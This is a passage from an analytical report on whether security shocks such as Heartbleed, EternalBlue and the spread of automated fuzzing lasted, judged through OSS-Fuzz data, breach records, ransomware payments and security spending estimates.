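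AFL, a free fuzzer that the Google engineer Michał Zalewski released in 2013, popularized the less demanding method in steps 1 to 5. In one demonstration, Zalewski gave it a text file containing only the word "hello" and a program that reads JPEG images. AFL turned the text into a valid image in about six hours on an eight-core machine.

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, the fund set up after Heartbleed. It fuzzes important open-source projects continuously and for free, once their developers have written fuzz targets, short programs that pass inputs to the code they want tested. Five months after launch, it was running 10 trillion inputs a day (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). By January 2025 it had fuzzed 1,288 projects (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*).

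| Date | Projects | Findings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | Over 1,000 bugs | Chang and colleagues |
| October 2020 | 316 | 23,907 public bug reports | Ding and Le Goues |
| April 2022 | Over 550 | 46,043 issues logged | Keller and colleagues |
| January 2025 | 1,288 | 72,660 issue reports | Shirai and colleagues |

Only some of these are security flaws. Chang and colleagues classed 264 of the first thousand as potential vulnerabilities, and Keller and colleagues put the share at 21%. *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects* gives the latest totals, more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs fixed by May 2025.

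### Two contests without human players

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has twice paid teams to automate the whole job of finding and fixing flaws. In its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, seven systems competed for nearly $4 million in prizes, defending their own programs and attacking each other's for 96 rounds without human help, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The programs, which the organizers had written for the contest, ran on a simplified operating system.

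The systems proved flaws in 20 of the 82 sets of programs, according to Chris Eagle, who helped design the contest. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, one of the simplest kinds of memory error. The winner, Mayhem, was the first machine invited to the human hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference (DARPA, 2016). It finished last there, though at times it was ahead of some human teams.

The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023–2025 planted flaws in real open-source software. The seven finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws. On average, the teams took 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task, though a task could end without a flaw being found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 planted flaws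 and patched 15. They also found one real bug, in the database SQLite (DARPA 2024).

The two finals differed too much for the change from 20 of 82 to 54 of 63 to measure a rate of progress. Fuzzing alone doesn't explain the 2025 result either. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code of all seven finalists and found that every team ran fuzzers in parallel, but six also used language models to write inputs for the fuzzers. The contests do show that by 2025 a machine could find and patch a flaw without human help.

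### What one more bug costs

Spending more on fuzzing yields less than one might expect. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs. They treated doubling the number of machines as doubling the number of inputs per minute, and estimated the effect by compressing the timelines of their runs.

With 512 machines, a fuzzer would need less than a minute to find the same bugs that one machine had found in almost six hours. But finding further bugs in a fixed amount of time required exponentially more machines.

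The reason is that bugs differ in how often a random input hits them. If the chance of hitting a bug with one input is *p*, the chance of hitting it at least once in *n* inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in a million triggers a bug, a million inputs have a 63% chance of finding it. A bug half as common takes two million inputs for the same chance, and one a quarter as common takes four million. In a program with a few easy bugs and many rare ones, fuzzing therefore finds new bugs more and more slowly.

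Suppose that a software maker's 100 machines find ten bugs in a 30-day month. The maker fixes all ten, and each further bug requires twice as many machines. An attacker using the same fuzzer would then get these results on average:

| Attacker's machines | Time to find the original ten | New bugs in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 days | 0 |
| 200 | 15 days | 1 |
| 800 | 3.75 days | 3 |
| 102,400 | 42 minutes | 10 |

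An attacker with a smaller budget than the maker's will mostly find bugs that the maker has already fixed, which gives an advantage to a large company that fuzzes its own code before release. An attacker with eight times the maker's budget finds only three new bugs, but one exploitable bug may be enough to break in, whereas the maker would have to find all of them.

Attackers also benefit because repeating a search takes few resources. They can fuzz a program that its maker has never fuzzed, or an old version that users haven't updated, and find the bugs that are easy to discover.

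In Böhme and Falk's own example, Google finds five more critical bugs in a month by going from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines would find another at about 15% or less, which seems too low by their own rule. If multiplying the machines by 100 yields five bugs, doubling them yields 0.75 on average, which gives the attacker roughly an even chance of finding at least one. Finding more bugs still gets steeply more expensive, but a defender can't count on being safe from an attacker with twice as many machines.

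Among other conditions, the rule also assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. A security researcher quoted by Böhme and Falk says a better one can cut the cost by orders of magnitude. Google showed this by having a language model write new fuzz targets. According to SC Media, they reached 370,000 more lines of code in 272 projects and exposed 26 flaws that the old targets could not have found. The Hacker News (2024) reported that one of the flaws was in OpenSSL.

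The rule also doesn't hold if only one bug is left, or if all the remaining bugs are equally hard to hit. Most of the runs were short, and when Böhme and Falk continued one for three months on a library called libxml2, progress sped up again after a slow phase. On some other programs, extra machines helped even less than the rule predicts. Böhme and Falk also assumed that machines share discoveries instantly, so real costs would be higher for everyone.

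### Whether the bugs run out

The rule suggests that findings should dwindle in a program that nobody changes. Real programs change all the time, and the OSS-Fuzz records show what fuzzing finds as they change.

How quickly the service catches a bug depends on which bugs one counts. Ding and Le Goues found a median of 5 days from a bug's introduction to its detection, and another 5.3 days until it was fixed. Keller and colleagues found that the median bug had been in the code for 324 days when developers fixed it, even though they took only 2 days after detection. The two studies date a bug's introduction differently. Ding and Le Goues used OSS-Fuzz's own estimate of when the program began to fail, while Keller and colleagues traced each bug to the code change that probably caused it. In 47% of cases, that change came before the project had joined OSS-Fuzz.

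So 5 days is the better guide to new mistakes in a project that already fuzzes, because the 324-day figure includes the backlog. Both are shorter than the 438-day median that an earlier study found for security flaws in general, although the samples differ and fuzzers don't find every kind of flaw.

Keller and colleagues also fitted a trend line to each project's findings. The rate of bug discovery was falling in 94.6% of 562 projects, but in only 51.9% of the 536 they could still test after removing bugs that were there before fuzzing began. The second figure is about what one would expect if new bugs kept arriving at a steady rate rather than running out.

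Shirai and colleagues saw the same pattern in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of them. The share fell to 20% in the second session and below 5% by the 26th, but then stayed close to 2.19% for more than two thousand sessions. Nearly all the projects ran one session a day, so at that rate a typical project would still have about eight days a year with a new bug (0.0219 × 365), years after fuzzing had found the easy ones.

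New code explains much of this. An earlier study cited by Shirai and colleagues traced 77% of fuzzing bugs to recent changes. Bugs also came in bursts in many of the projects Ding and Le Goues followed. In mbedtls, an encryption library, the code kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzer reached barely changed, so more and more of the program went untested.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further and argues from the theory of computation that the supply of flaws may be practically unlimited. Even if that is right in principle, the effort needed to find the next flaw matters more to an attacker. The OSS-Fuzz figures suggest that fuzzing makes the remaining old flaws hard to find, while developers keep adding new ones that are easy to find.

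Fuzzing also has blind spots. A fuzzer that looks for crashes will miss, for example, a flaw that lets the wrong person log in. Keller and colleagues found that only 9.2% of fuzzing bugs were of the same type as a vulnerability published for the same project. Walden's study of OpenSSL found that all 16 flaws with a recorded discovery technique by 2019 came from fuzzing, but OpenSSL published far more than 16 flaws in those years, and people may be more likely to mention a tool than hours of reading. The old flaws that AISLE reported in 2026 had survived years of fuzzing.

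### Whether attackers gained

Attackers rarely reveal how they found a flaw, so there is little direct evidence. The best-documented case concerns Android phones. In November 2017 syzbot, a public service that fuzzes the Linux kernel, reported a memory flaw in code that Android also uses. Linux developers fixed it in early 2018, but the fix never reached many phones. *Bad Binder* (Stone, 2019) describes how a Google team found evidence in 2019 that someone was using the flaw in real attacks. The attackers could have learned of it from syzbot's public report, but nobody has shown that they did.

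OSS-Fuzz creates a similar risk. It publishes each bug report 30 days after a fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first, and the report includes a file that triggers the bug. Ding and Le Goues found that 22% of the public bugs had no fix. More than half of those were crashes that developers couldn't reliably reproduce, and many of the rest were minor. Only 98 of the 23,907 bugs had an identifiable CVE number, so a company that relied on the CVE list to decide what to patch would have missed nearly all of them.

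A 2023 attack supports the opposite view, that capable attackers don't need fuzzers. Spyware makers broke into iPhones through a flaw in libwebp, an image library. OSS-Fuzz had tested libwebp for years and missed the flaw, because triggering it takes a set of carefully matched values that random changes almost never produce. Whoever found it probably did so by reading the code.

The largest opportunity for attackers probably came before projects joined OSS-Fuzz. A fuzzing session lasts about ten minutes by default, so an attacker with a laptop could have found many of the bugs that turned up in a project's first session. AFL had been free for three years before Google's service started, and nobody knows how many such bugs attackers collected in that time, or how many were worth exploiting.

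Whether a maker's fuzzing disarms attackers depends on how often two parties find the same flaw. Two 2017 studies tried to measure this. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. In a year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws behind them. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

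The gap between the estimates makes sense because the private collection belonged to people who look for flaws that others are likely to miss, whereas Herr and his colleagues counted duplicate reports on products that many researchers were searching at once. The lower estimate is the better guide for a spy agency's best exploits, and at that rate public bug-hunting removes about one in seventeen each year.

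Neither study isolates flaws found by fuzzing. Different people's discoveries probably overlap more when they use fuzzing, since they run the same few fuzzers on the same programs, and Böhme and Falk found that finding the same flaws again takes little computing power. If so, a software maker's own fuzzing does most to stop attackers who rely on standard tools and much less to stop those who search by hand.

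Fuzzing probably helped defenders more than attackers in the projects that adopted it. Developers can test each change before it ships, and once users install a fix, no attacker can exploit that bug against them. Only attackers benefit from fuzzing in software that nobody fuzzes defensively, such as the code in many cheap devices.

### Languages that prevent the flaw

Fuzzing can easily get credit for progress that came from memory-safe languages. Most of the serious flaws it finds are memory errors, like Heartbleed. Languages such as C and C++ permit these errors, but memory-safe languages, including Java and Rust, prevent most of them by checking how a program uses memory before or while it runs.

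Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), by Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google. In 2025 the share fell below 20%. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall only because other flaws became more common.

Google fuzzed Android throughout this period, but it attributes the drop mainly to its decision to write most new code in memory-safe languages. Its estimates for Android support this, with about 1,000 memory flaws per million lines of C and C++ code and 0.2 per million lines of Rust. People have had longer to find flaws in the older C and C++ code, which exaggerates the difference but is very unlikely to explain all of a 5,000-fold gap.

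Android's old C and C++ code got safer too, even though Google left most of it in place. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Fuzzing presumably accounts for some of that, along with reviews and ordinary use. Fuzzing and safer languages therefore complement each other, because fuzzing clears flaws from old code while safer languages slow the supply of new ones. But most of Android's fall in memory flaws since 2019 should not count as an effect of fuzzing.

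### Grading fuzzing

Fuzzing has no obvious starting date, which makes it hard to compare with an earlier trend. The most useful date is the launch of OSS-Fuzz in December 2016, because many projects first started fuzzing then.

Breach rates get the grade *cannot be measured*. Records of break-ins rarely show how the flaw the attacker used was first found, and nobody can count the breaches avoided because a maker fixed a bug in time. We can infer little from the lack of known attacks, since an attack through a flaw found by fuzzing looks like any other.

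Spending also gets a score of *cannot be measured*. Google was using more than 25,000 machines for fuzzing by 2020, but there is no comparable series for other companies. Fuzzing may also replace other costs. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of machines and bug handling with the cost of responding to vulnerabilities later. If the later savings are larger, a company could fuzz more while spending less on security overall.

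The change in practice is rated *lasting*, with high confidence, and *ecosystem-wide*, with moderate confidence. More than five years after its launch, OSS-Fuzz covered over 550 projects, and that number has more than doubled since. Most organizations have never run a fuzzer, so the *ecosystem-wide* rating rests on the same argument as for Spectre, that a small number of makers changed software that almost everyone uses. Shirai and colleagues cite an estimate that over 96% of commercial code contains open-source components.

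Of the five cases, automated fuzzing is the most like a new capability. No patch can remove it, and better fuzzers find more bugs in code that had seemed to have none left. The outcome also depended on Google's choice to provide the machines, because the maintainers of most open-source projects could never have afforded them, and attackers could have started fuzzing without waiting for the maintainers.

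## Checking the cases against overall breach and spending records

So far, eight of the ten grades for breach rates and spending are *cannot be measured*, mostly because nobody could trace particular breaches or budgets to the event. Overall records allow a rougher check. If Heartbleed had set off a large wave of breaches, the total should have jumped in 2014, even though the records can't show which breaches began with it.

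### Marking the events on a long series

The check applies the trend comparison used for the grades to data series covering several years before and after an event. The events are Stuxnet (2010), Heartbleed (April 2014), the launch of OSS-Fuzz (December 2016), EternalBlue (spring 2017), and Spectre and Meltdown (January 2018). The last three fall within 13 months, so their effects would be hard to separate in yearly figures.

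Several factors can create an apparent change in breach records or hide a real one. A new reporting law or a broader definition of a breach adds incidents that would previously have gone unrecorded. The latest counts are too low because many recent breaches haven't been discovered yet.

A few very large losses can also dominate an average. Suppose that 99 incidents cost $603,000 each and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $10.6 million, nearly 18 times the typical loss. If no giant loss occurs the next year, the average drops to $603,000, although the threat may not have changed. The median, or middle value, is $603,000 in both years.

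### A flat decade in the US record

Alarming statistics about data theft were common by the mid-2010s. The security company Symantec, for instance, reported that the number of exposed records rose 493% from 2012 to 2013. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest asked in *Hype and heavy tails* (2016) whether such figures reflected a real trend.

They took 2,253 US breaches between January 2005 and September 2015 from a list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California nonprofit. They analyzed malicious breaches, such as hacking and theft by insiders, separately from negligent ones, such as lost laptops, which were almost twice as common. Their model lets the average number of breaches per day, μ, change over time:

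log μ = b₀ + b₁t + b₂t² + …

Here t is the number of years since the start of 2005. If b₀ alone describes the data well enough, the rate was constant. The coefficient b₁ adds steady growth or decline, and the later ones let the trend bend. Extra terms always improve the fit a little, even when they only follow noise, so the researchers chose the version with the lowest score on the Bayesian Information Criterion:

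BIC = −2L + k log n

L is the logarithm of the probability of the observed data under the model, k is the number of coefficients and n is the number of data points. The second part penalizes complexity. With about 3,900 days of data, an extra coefficient has to make the data roughly 60 times more probable to lower the score.

No term beyond b₀ passed that test for either kind of breach. A more lenient criterion, requiring less than a threefold improvement, gave the same result. There was also no trend in the number of records per breach or in the frequency of breaches that exposed at least half a million records.

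The 493% rise Symantec reported included a breach first reported at 200 million records and later cut to 3.1 million. Correcting that error reduced the rise to 282%. But when researchers simulated breaches with no underlying change from year to year, the total still rose by that much in 17.6% of the yearly comparisons, because one huge breach can account for most of a year's records.

The decade of data includes Stuxnet and Heartbleed but is a weak test of both. Stuxnet wrecked machines, whereas the dataset covers exposed personal records. The data end only 17 months after Heartbleed. The model's constant rate is about 73 malicious breaches a year, with a random scatter of about 10 if breaches on different days are independent. By that estimate, a rise of less than about 25% after April 2014 would be hard to tell from chance. The model is also designed to detect gradual change, and Edwards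 and colleagues concede that it might miss a recent jump. The record is therefore decent evidence that reported thefts did not double after Heartbleed, but it can't exclude a modest rise.

Edwards and colleagues suggest that the rate may have stayed flat because defenders improved at about the same pace as attackers.

### A steep rise in a larger database

By contrast, the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) found that significant incidents rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024. Cyentia, a US research firm, used a database of more than 150,000 incidents built from company filings, lawsuits, breach notices and other public sources.

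Cyentia also modeled the chance that a typical organization has at least one incident in a year, which rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. Nobody knows how many organizations exist worldwide, so Cyentia divided by the number already in the database. Both figures are therefore upper estimates, because the database leaves out every firm with no known incident. The rise is still informative, but the 9.3% isn't a suitable estimate of risk for an insurer's randomly chosen client.

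The number of incidents rose steadily at first, leveled off in about 2013 and began rising again in about 2019. Stuxnet came after the first rise had begun, and Heartbleed, the launch of OSS-Fuzz, EternalBlue and Spectre all came during the plateau. None of the five coincided with a change in the trend.

However, the plateau can be read in more than one way. The Cyentia Institute attributes it to attackers who had learned to work quietly and to investigators who had shifted their focus to those attackers. If so, fewer incidents became public, and a rise caused by Heartbleed could be hidden among the undisclosed ones. But this can't explain why WannaCry and NotPetya barely show in the data, since both were very public. A more likely reason is that the database counts incidents regardless of size, so a worm that costs one company a billion dollars can add as little to the count as a burglary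 at a dentist's office.

The average also combines opposite trends for small and large firms. The annual risk more than doubled for firms with under $1 billion in revenue, but fell for those above $100 billion, by half according to the study's summary and by a third according to its main text. Cyentia can only guess at the reasons, which may include criminals moving to larger numbers of easy targets and big companies having bigger security budgets and stricter regulators. The overall rate can rise while the best-funded defenders become safer, so forecasts for a global bank and a small manufacturer should start from different trends.

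Losses also grew. The inflation-adjusted median rose from $190,000 to $2.9 million, and as a share of the victim's revenue it rose from 0.08% to 0.65%. The $2.9 million looks high, though, because it is the end point of a trend line, and elsewhere the study gives a median of $950,000 for 2024 incidents. The typical loss has grown fivefold or fifteenfold, depending on which figure is right.

Most incidents in the database have no loss figure, so the loss estimates depend heavily on which victims disclose one. A second collection of 2024 incidents, drawn from media coverage, had a median loss of $28.5 million, presumably because journalists favor large incidents. That collection was more useful for spotting late discovery. The main database showed a drop in incidents at the end of 2024, but the media search found more than 3,500 for that quarter, enough to fill the gap.

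### Why the two records disagree

The two records differ partly because the data in *Hype and heavy tails* stop in 2015, about four years before the second climb. But the records also differ in the years they both cover, when the Cyentia count rose until about 2013 and the other was flat.

The two studies count different things. Edwards and colleagues left out about half of the 4,571 breaches on the Clearinghouse's list because the number of records exposed was unknown. If such breaches became more common over the decade, the number of breaches of known size could stay flat while the total grew. Their data also cover only US breaches of personal information. Cyentia includes outages, fraud and ransomware, which may not expose anyone's data.

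Disclosure laws probably explain some of the early climb, as the Cyentia Institute says. They explain the second climb less well, at least in the US, where 48 of 50 states already had such laws by January 2015. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) added new reporting duties in May 2018, so it may explain part of the later rise there.

The rise since 2019 therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain. It is much less clear whether breaches became more frequent between 2008 and 2013. Edwards and colleagues propose testing the effect of reporting laws with an interrupted regression, the same kind of comparison this report uses for its grades. Because states passed their laws in different years, such a test could show how much of the early rise came from better reporting.

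### Ransomware as a business

The Cyentia Institute attributes the second climb mainly to ransomware, which the pandemic made worse. Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's files and demand money to unlock them or keep them private.

A thief who steals data to sell can profit only from victims that hold data others will buy, such as credit card numbers. A ransomware gang charges victims to recover their own files, so almost any organization is worth attacking, including small firms whose data would interest nobody else.

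The gang also needs to collect money from a stranger, often in another country, without a bank that could block or reverse the payment, and cryptocurrency makes this possible. Banks and other financial companies report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, a US Treasury bureau, whose *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) found that 97% of reported ransomware payments were in Bitcoin.

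Its reports also describe a division of labor in which some criminals specialize in breaking into networks and sell that access to the gangs. Several gangs may buy from the same seller. Victims usually negotiate over Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. FinCEN counted 267 ransomware variants in three years.

Financial companies' reports provide a third view of the breach rate because they don't depend on victims going public. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, provides a fourth. Articles that report its yearly figures include IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*, The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

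| Year | Incidents reported to FinCEN | Payments reported to FinCEN | Payments traced by Chainalysis | Share of victims who paid, per Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,403 | – | $983 million | – |
| 2022 | 1,206 | About $620 million | $567 million | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 1,512 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | 1,476 | $734 million | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | – | – | About $820 million so far | 28.8% |

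Ransomware had become a large business by the early 2020s. FinCEN gives two different totals for ransomware payments in the nine years to 2021, $1.56 billion and $2.4 billion. Whichever is right, victims paid at least 45% as much in 2023 alone as in those nine years. Since 2021, however, the number of reported incidents has barely grown, and payments have gone up and down. FinCEN connects the fall in payments in 2024 to police operations against two of the biggest gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024.

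These flat counts don't necessarily contradict Cyentia's rising ones. Victims who refuse to pay seldom appear in FinCEN's data (only 176 of its 7,395 reports), and Chainalysis found that refusals were becoming more common. In 2025 the number of attacks claimed by gangs rose by 50%, while the share of victims who paid fell from 63.8% to 28.8%. If these figures are right, about a third fewer victims paid. The median payment more than quadrupled, to nearly $60,000, which kept the gangs' total income from falling as far.

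That income was about 8% lower than in 2024 and somewhat lower than in 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. But the decline from 2024 may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. It raised its 2024 figure from $813 million to $892 million for that reason, and it expects the 2025 figure to grow to around $900 million in the same way.

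The evidence that ransomware was the main cause of the second climb is good but circumstantial. Cyentia infers it from the timing and from ransomware's growing share of incidents, but the pandemic pushed work online during the same period. Cryptocurrency alone can't explain the growth of ransomware either. FinCEN's data include ransomware payments from 2013, so the payment method was available about six years before the incident count turned upward.

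The ways attackers get in changed around the same time. Exploits against internet-facing applications played a part in 5% of incidents with a known method in both 2016 and 2018. That share rose to 38% in 2022 and was 34% in 2024. The increase came after EternalBlue, and no single famous flaw set it off. The Cyentia Institute thinks it reflects the growing number of systems that companies expose to the internet. Ransomware probably contributed too, by making more of those systems worth breaking into.

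Retail moved in the opposite direction, with its median loss per incident falling from $6.5 million in 2008 to about $142,000 in 2024. Cyentia suspects that stricter rules for handling card data and the use of chip cards left less for thieves to take. If that is right, the largest rises and falls in the record had more to do with what attackers could earn from a break-in than with new ways of breaking in. To anticipate the next shift, it would therefore help to ask whether a new capability makes a new group of victims profitable to attack.

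### Security spending since 2014

The research company Gartner publishes the most widely quoted estimates of world spending on security. Gartner (2014) put that year's total at $71.1 billion. Its September 2026 forecast, described by the Software Strategies Blog, puts the 2026 total at $247.5 billion. The two figures imply growth of about 11% a year, but they don't measure quite the same thing.

Gartner (2017) estimated spending at $89.1 billion for 2017 and forecast $96.3 billion for 2018. Eight months later, Gartner (2018) added several product categories, changed its method and restated 2017 as $101.5 billion, with a new figure of $114.2 billion for 2018. Comparing the original 2017 estimate with the new 2018 figure produces an apparent 28% surge right after WannaCry, NotPetya and Spectre. Under the new definition, growth was 12.4%. Removing the effect of this change alone lowers average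 growth between 2014 and 2026 to about 10% a year.

Later revisions could mislead in the other direction. Gartner (2022) forecast security spending of $188.3 billion for 2023, and Gartner (2023) barely changed that, to $188.1 billion, while forecasting $215 billion for 2024. But *Forecast*, Gartner's October 2024 update (Upadhyay, Contu and colleagues, 2024), put 2024 at only $183 billion. Comparing that with the earlier $188.1 billion for 2023 would suggest that spending shrank in 2024, although the update put growth that year at 13.4%. Estimates for 2026 have been steadier, rising from $239.8 billion in Gartner (2025) to $244 billion in *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025), and then to the current $247.5 billion.

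The safest comparison uses growth rates from within a single forecast:

| Year | Growth in security spending | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 7.9% | Gartner, August 2014 |
| 2015 | 4.7% | Gartner (2015), September |
| 2017 | 8.4% | Gartner, December 2017 |
| 2018 | 12.4% | Gartner, August 2018 |
| 2019 | 8.7% | Gartner, August 2018 |
| 2023 | 11.3% | Gartner, October 2022 |
| 2025 | 10.1% | Gartner, July 2025 |
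| 2026 | 13.6% | Software Strategies Blog, September 2026 |

Several of these figures are forecasts made before the year had ended or even begun, and exchange rates affect all of them. Without currency movements, growth in 2026 would be 12.7%.

Heartbleed had no visible effect on security spending. Four months after it became public, Gartner expected spending to grow by 8.2% in 2015. A year later, Gartner estimated growth at 4.7% and said it had lowered its forecast because prices of mature security products were falling. None of these figures goes back far enough to show whether Stuxnet had an effect.

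Not all of the faster growth in 2018 came from the new definition. Two large categories, security services and network equipment, had almost the same 2017 total in Gartner's December 2017 and August 2018 forecasts, so the change in scope can hardly have affected them. Yet between those forecasts Gartner raised its estimate of their combined 2018 growth from 8.4% to 12.8%, a difference of about $2 billion.

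Some of that money may have been a response to the attacks of 2017, but GDPR took effect in 2018, and Spectre and Meltdown became public the same year. Gartner expected at least 30% of organizations to pay for consulting or other help in complying with GDPR, and expected privacy concerns to drive at least a tenth of demand for security services. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from each cause, so EternalBlue's grade for spending remains *cannot be measured*.

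Security's share of IT spending has also grown. Gartner (2014) put all IT spending that year at $3.75 trillion, which makes security's share 1.9%. According to the Software Strategies Blog, the total was $5.04 trillion in 2024 and will be $6.39 trillion in 2026, which makes security's share 3.8% and 3.9%. The broader definition of security accounts for some of the increase, but far from all of it. The share has barely moved since 2024 because spending on AI servers has made the total grow almost as fast as security spending.

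These shares are lower than security's share of a typical company's IT budget because the world total includes home computers, mobile phones and phone bills. Without devices and telecom services, the 2014 share would have been about 5%.

### Whether companies pay before or after an attack

Maersk approved nearly every security request after NotPetya, which fits the common view that companies pay for security only after they have been hurt. In December 2017, Gartner research director Ruggero Contu similarly attributed a large portion of overall security spending to organizations' reactions to breaches. He expected WannaCry, NotPetya and the data breach at the credit bureau Equifax to affect budgets directly "because these types of attacks last up to three years".

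Contu presumably meant that the attacks' effect on spending would last that long, since the attacks themselves ended much sooner. If so, the estimate matches the three-year limit for a *transient* shift, but it was a prediction made within months of the attacks, and Gartner did not explain how it arrived at the number.

Its supporting evidence was a survey of 512 people in eight countries. Just over half named security risks as the main reason for their spending, and that group most often named a breach as the biggest risk. The survey took place in spring 2016, a year before WannaCry, and its questions were about motives. Someone who fears a breach may spend before one happens, so the answers don't show whether budgets rose before or after attacks.

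Laws can also lead companies to spend on security before they are attacked. Edwards and colleagues describe an economic model by Sasha Romanosky and others in which mandatory disclosure makes a breach more expensive for the company that suffers it, which would probably lead companies to invest more in security. The GDPR spending of 2018 fits that pattern, since much of it went on compliance by companies that had not necessarily been attacked.

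A better test would follow the budgets of several hundred companies for five years before and after a breach, and compare them with those of similar companies that had no breach. It should look at the level of spending as well as its growth. Suppose a company's budget normally grows by 8% a year, but grows by 13% in the year after an attack before returning to 8%. The budget then stays almost 5% above its old path permanently. By the rules used here that is a *lasting* shift, though it would look *transient* from the growth rate alone.

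## Adding up the cases and testing the choice of cases

The five cases have fifteen grades between them, and more than half are *cannot be measured*.

| Case | Breach rates | Spending | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Cannot be measured | Cannot be measured | Lasting, local |
| Heartbleed | Cannot be measured | Lasting, local | Lasting, local |
| EternalBlue | Transient, ecosystem-wide | Cannot be measured | Lasting, local |
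| Spectre and Meltdown | Cannot be measured | Cannot be measured | Lasting, ecosystem-wide |
| Automated fuzzing | Cannot be measured | Cannot be measured | Lasting, ecosystem-wide |

All five cases changed practice for more than five years, and in two of them the change reached organizations in general. No case is known to have raised breach rates permanently, but only EternalBlue left a record clear enough to check. It is therefore the only one of the five shocks that we can say the ecosystem absorbed. The other four may have had effects that nobody could see.

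### What five cases can support

A simple way to turn such a count into a forecast is the rule of succession, which goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an outcome occurred in k of n past cases, its probability in the next case is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule adds two imaginary cases, one with the outcome and one without, so it gives 50% when there are no real cases.

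If none of five cases had the outcome, Laplace's rule gives an estimated rate of 1/7, or 14%. The rule treats every possible rate as equally likely at the start, so after these five cases the probability that the true rate is above r is (1 − r)⁶. That probability falls to 5% when r is about 39%, so five cases without the outcome are still compatible with a rate of more than one in three.

Using 14% for breach rates would treat four *cannot be measured* grades as evidence that nothing lasting happened. Counting only EternalBlue gives zero out of one, for an estimate of 33% and an upper limit of 78%. Most of that 33% comes from the rule's two imaginary cases, so it is very weak evidence about security.

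For practice, five cases in five give an estimate of 86%. EternalBlue's grade is the most doubtful, because Microsoft had declared the old file-sharing protocol obsolete four years before WannaCry. Changing that grade to *none* makes it four in five and lowers the estimate to 71%. The estimate for spending is even more fragile, because its only measured case is Heartbleed, graded with low confidence. Changing that grade cuts the estimate from 67% to 33%. Two cases in five show a lasting, ecosystem-wide change in practice, which gives an estimate of 43%, with a 95% range from 12% to 78%.

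The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but they are not. The fund that technology companies set up after Heartbleed helped launch OSS-Fuzz, so two of the five practice grades partly reflect the same reaction. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the formula gives.

### How the choice of cases may mislead

People remember the security scares that hurt somebody or forced an expensive repair, and forget warnings that came to nothing. A list of famous events will therefore exaggerate how often an alarm leads to lasting change. The exaggeration is probably greatest for changes in practice, since Heartbleed is famous partly for the rescue of OpenSSL that followed.

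A second bias works the other way, because such a list includes only events with a date and so misses some of the largest changes, which happened gradually. Ransomware, for example, grew over several years and probably did more than any single flaw to raise the number of incidents after 2019. Lists of dated events also favor single flaws over ways for attackers to make money, and vendors can patch only the flaws.

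The first bias mostly inflates the figure for practice and the second lowers the figure for breach rates, so they don't cancel out. Grading more cases is one way to see how much they matter. The five below are an older wave of attacks, a toolkit, an attack that needed no software flaw, a recent flaw and a false alarm.

### The Windows worms of 2001–2004

Disastrous worms were common in the early 2000s. Jason Healey, now a researcher at Columbia University, was on the security team of an investment bank when SQL Slammer struck in January 2003. The bank disconnected from the internet for a week. Healey (2026) writes in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that the worm reached essentially every vulnerable machine within ten minutes of its release.

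*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in today's money. There was one a year from 1998 to 2000, then eleven in total from 2001 to 2004, and none in 2005 or 2006. This pattern supports a grade of *transient* and *ecosystem-wide* for breach rates, but with low confidence, because three years is a short baseline and a list of catastrophes misses quieter break-ins, which Healey says professional criminals and spies stepped up in the mid-2000s. Hostile scanning also outlasted the worms. *A Brief History of Scanning* (Allman, Paxson and Terrell) studied 12.5 years of scanning at one site and found that it began in the late 1990s and became a routine part of internet traffic.

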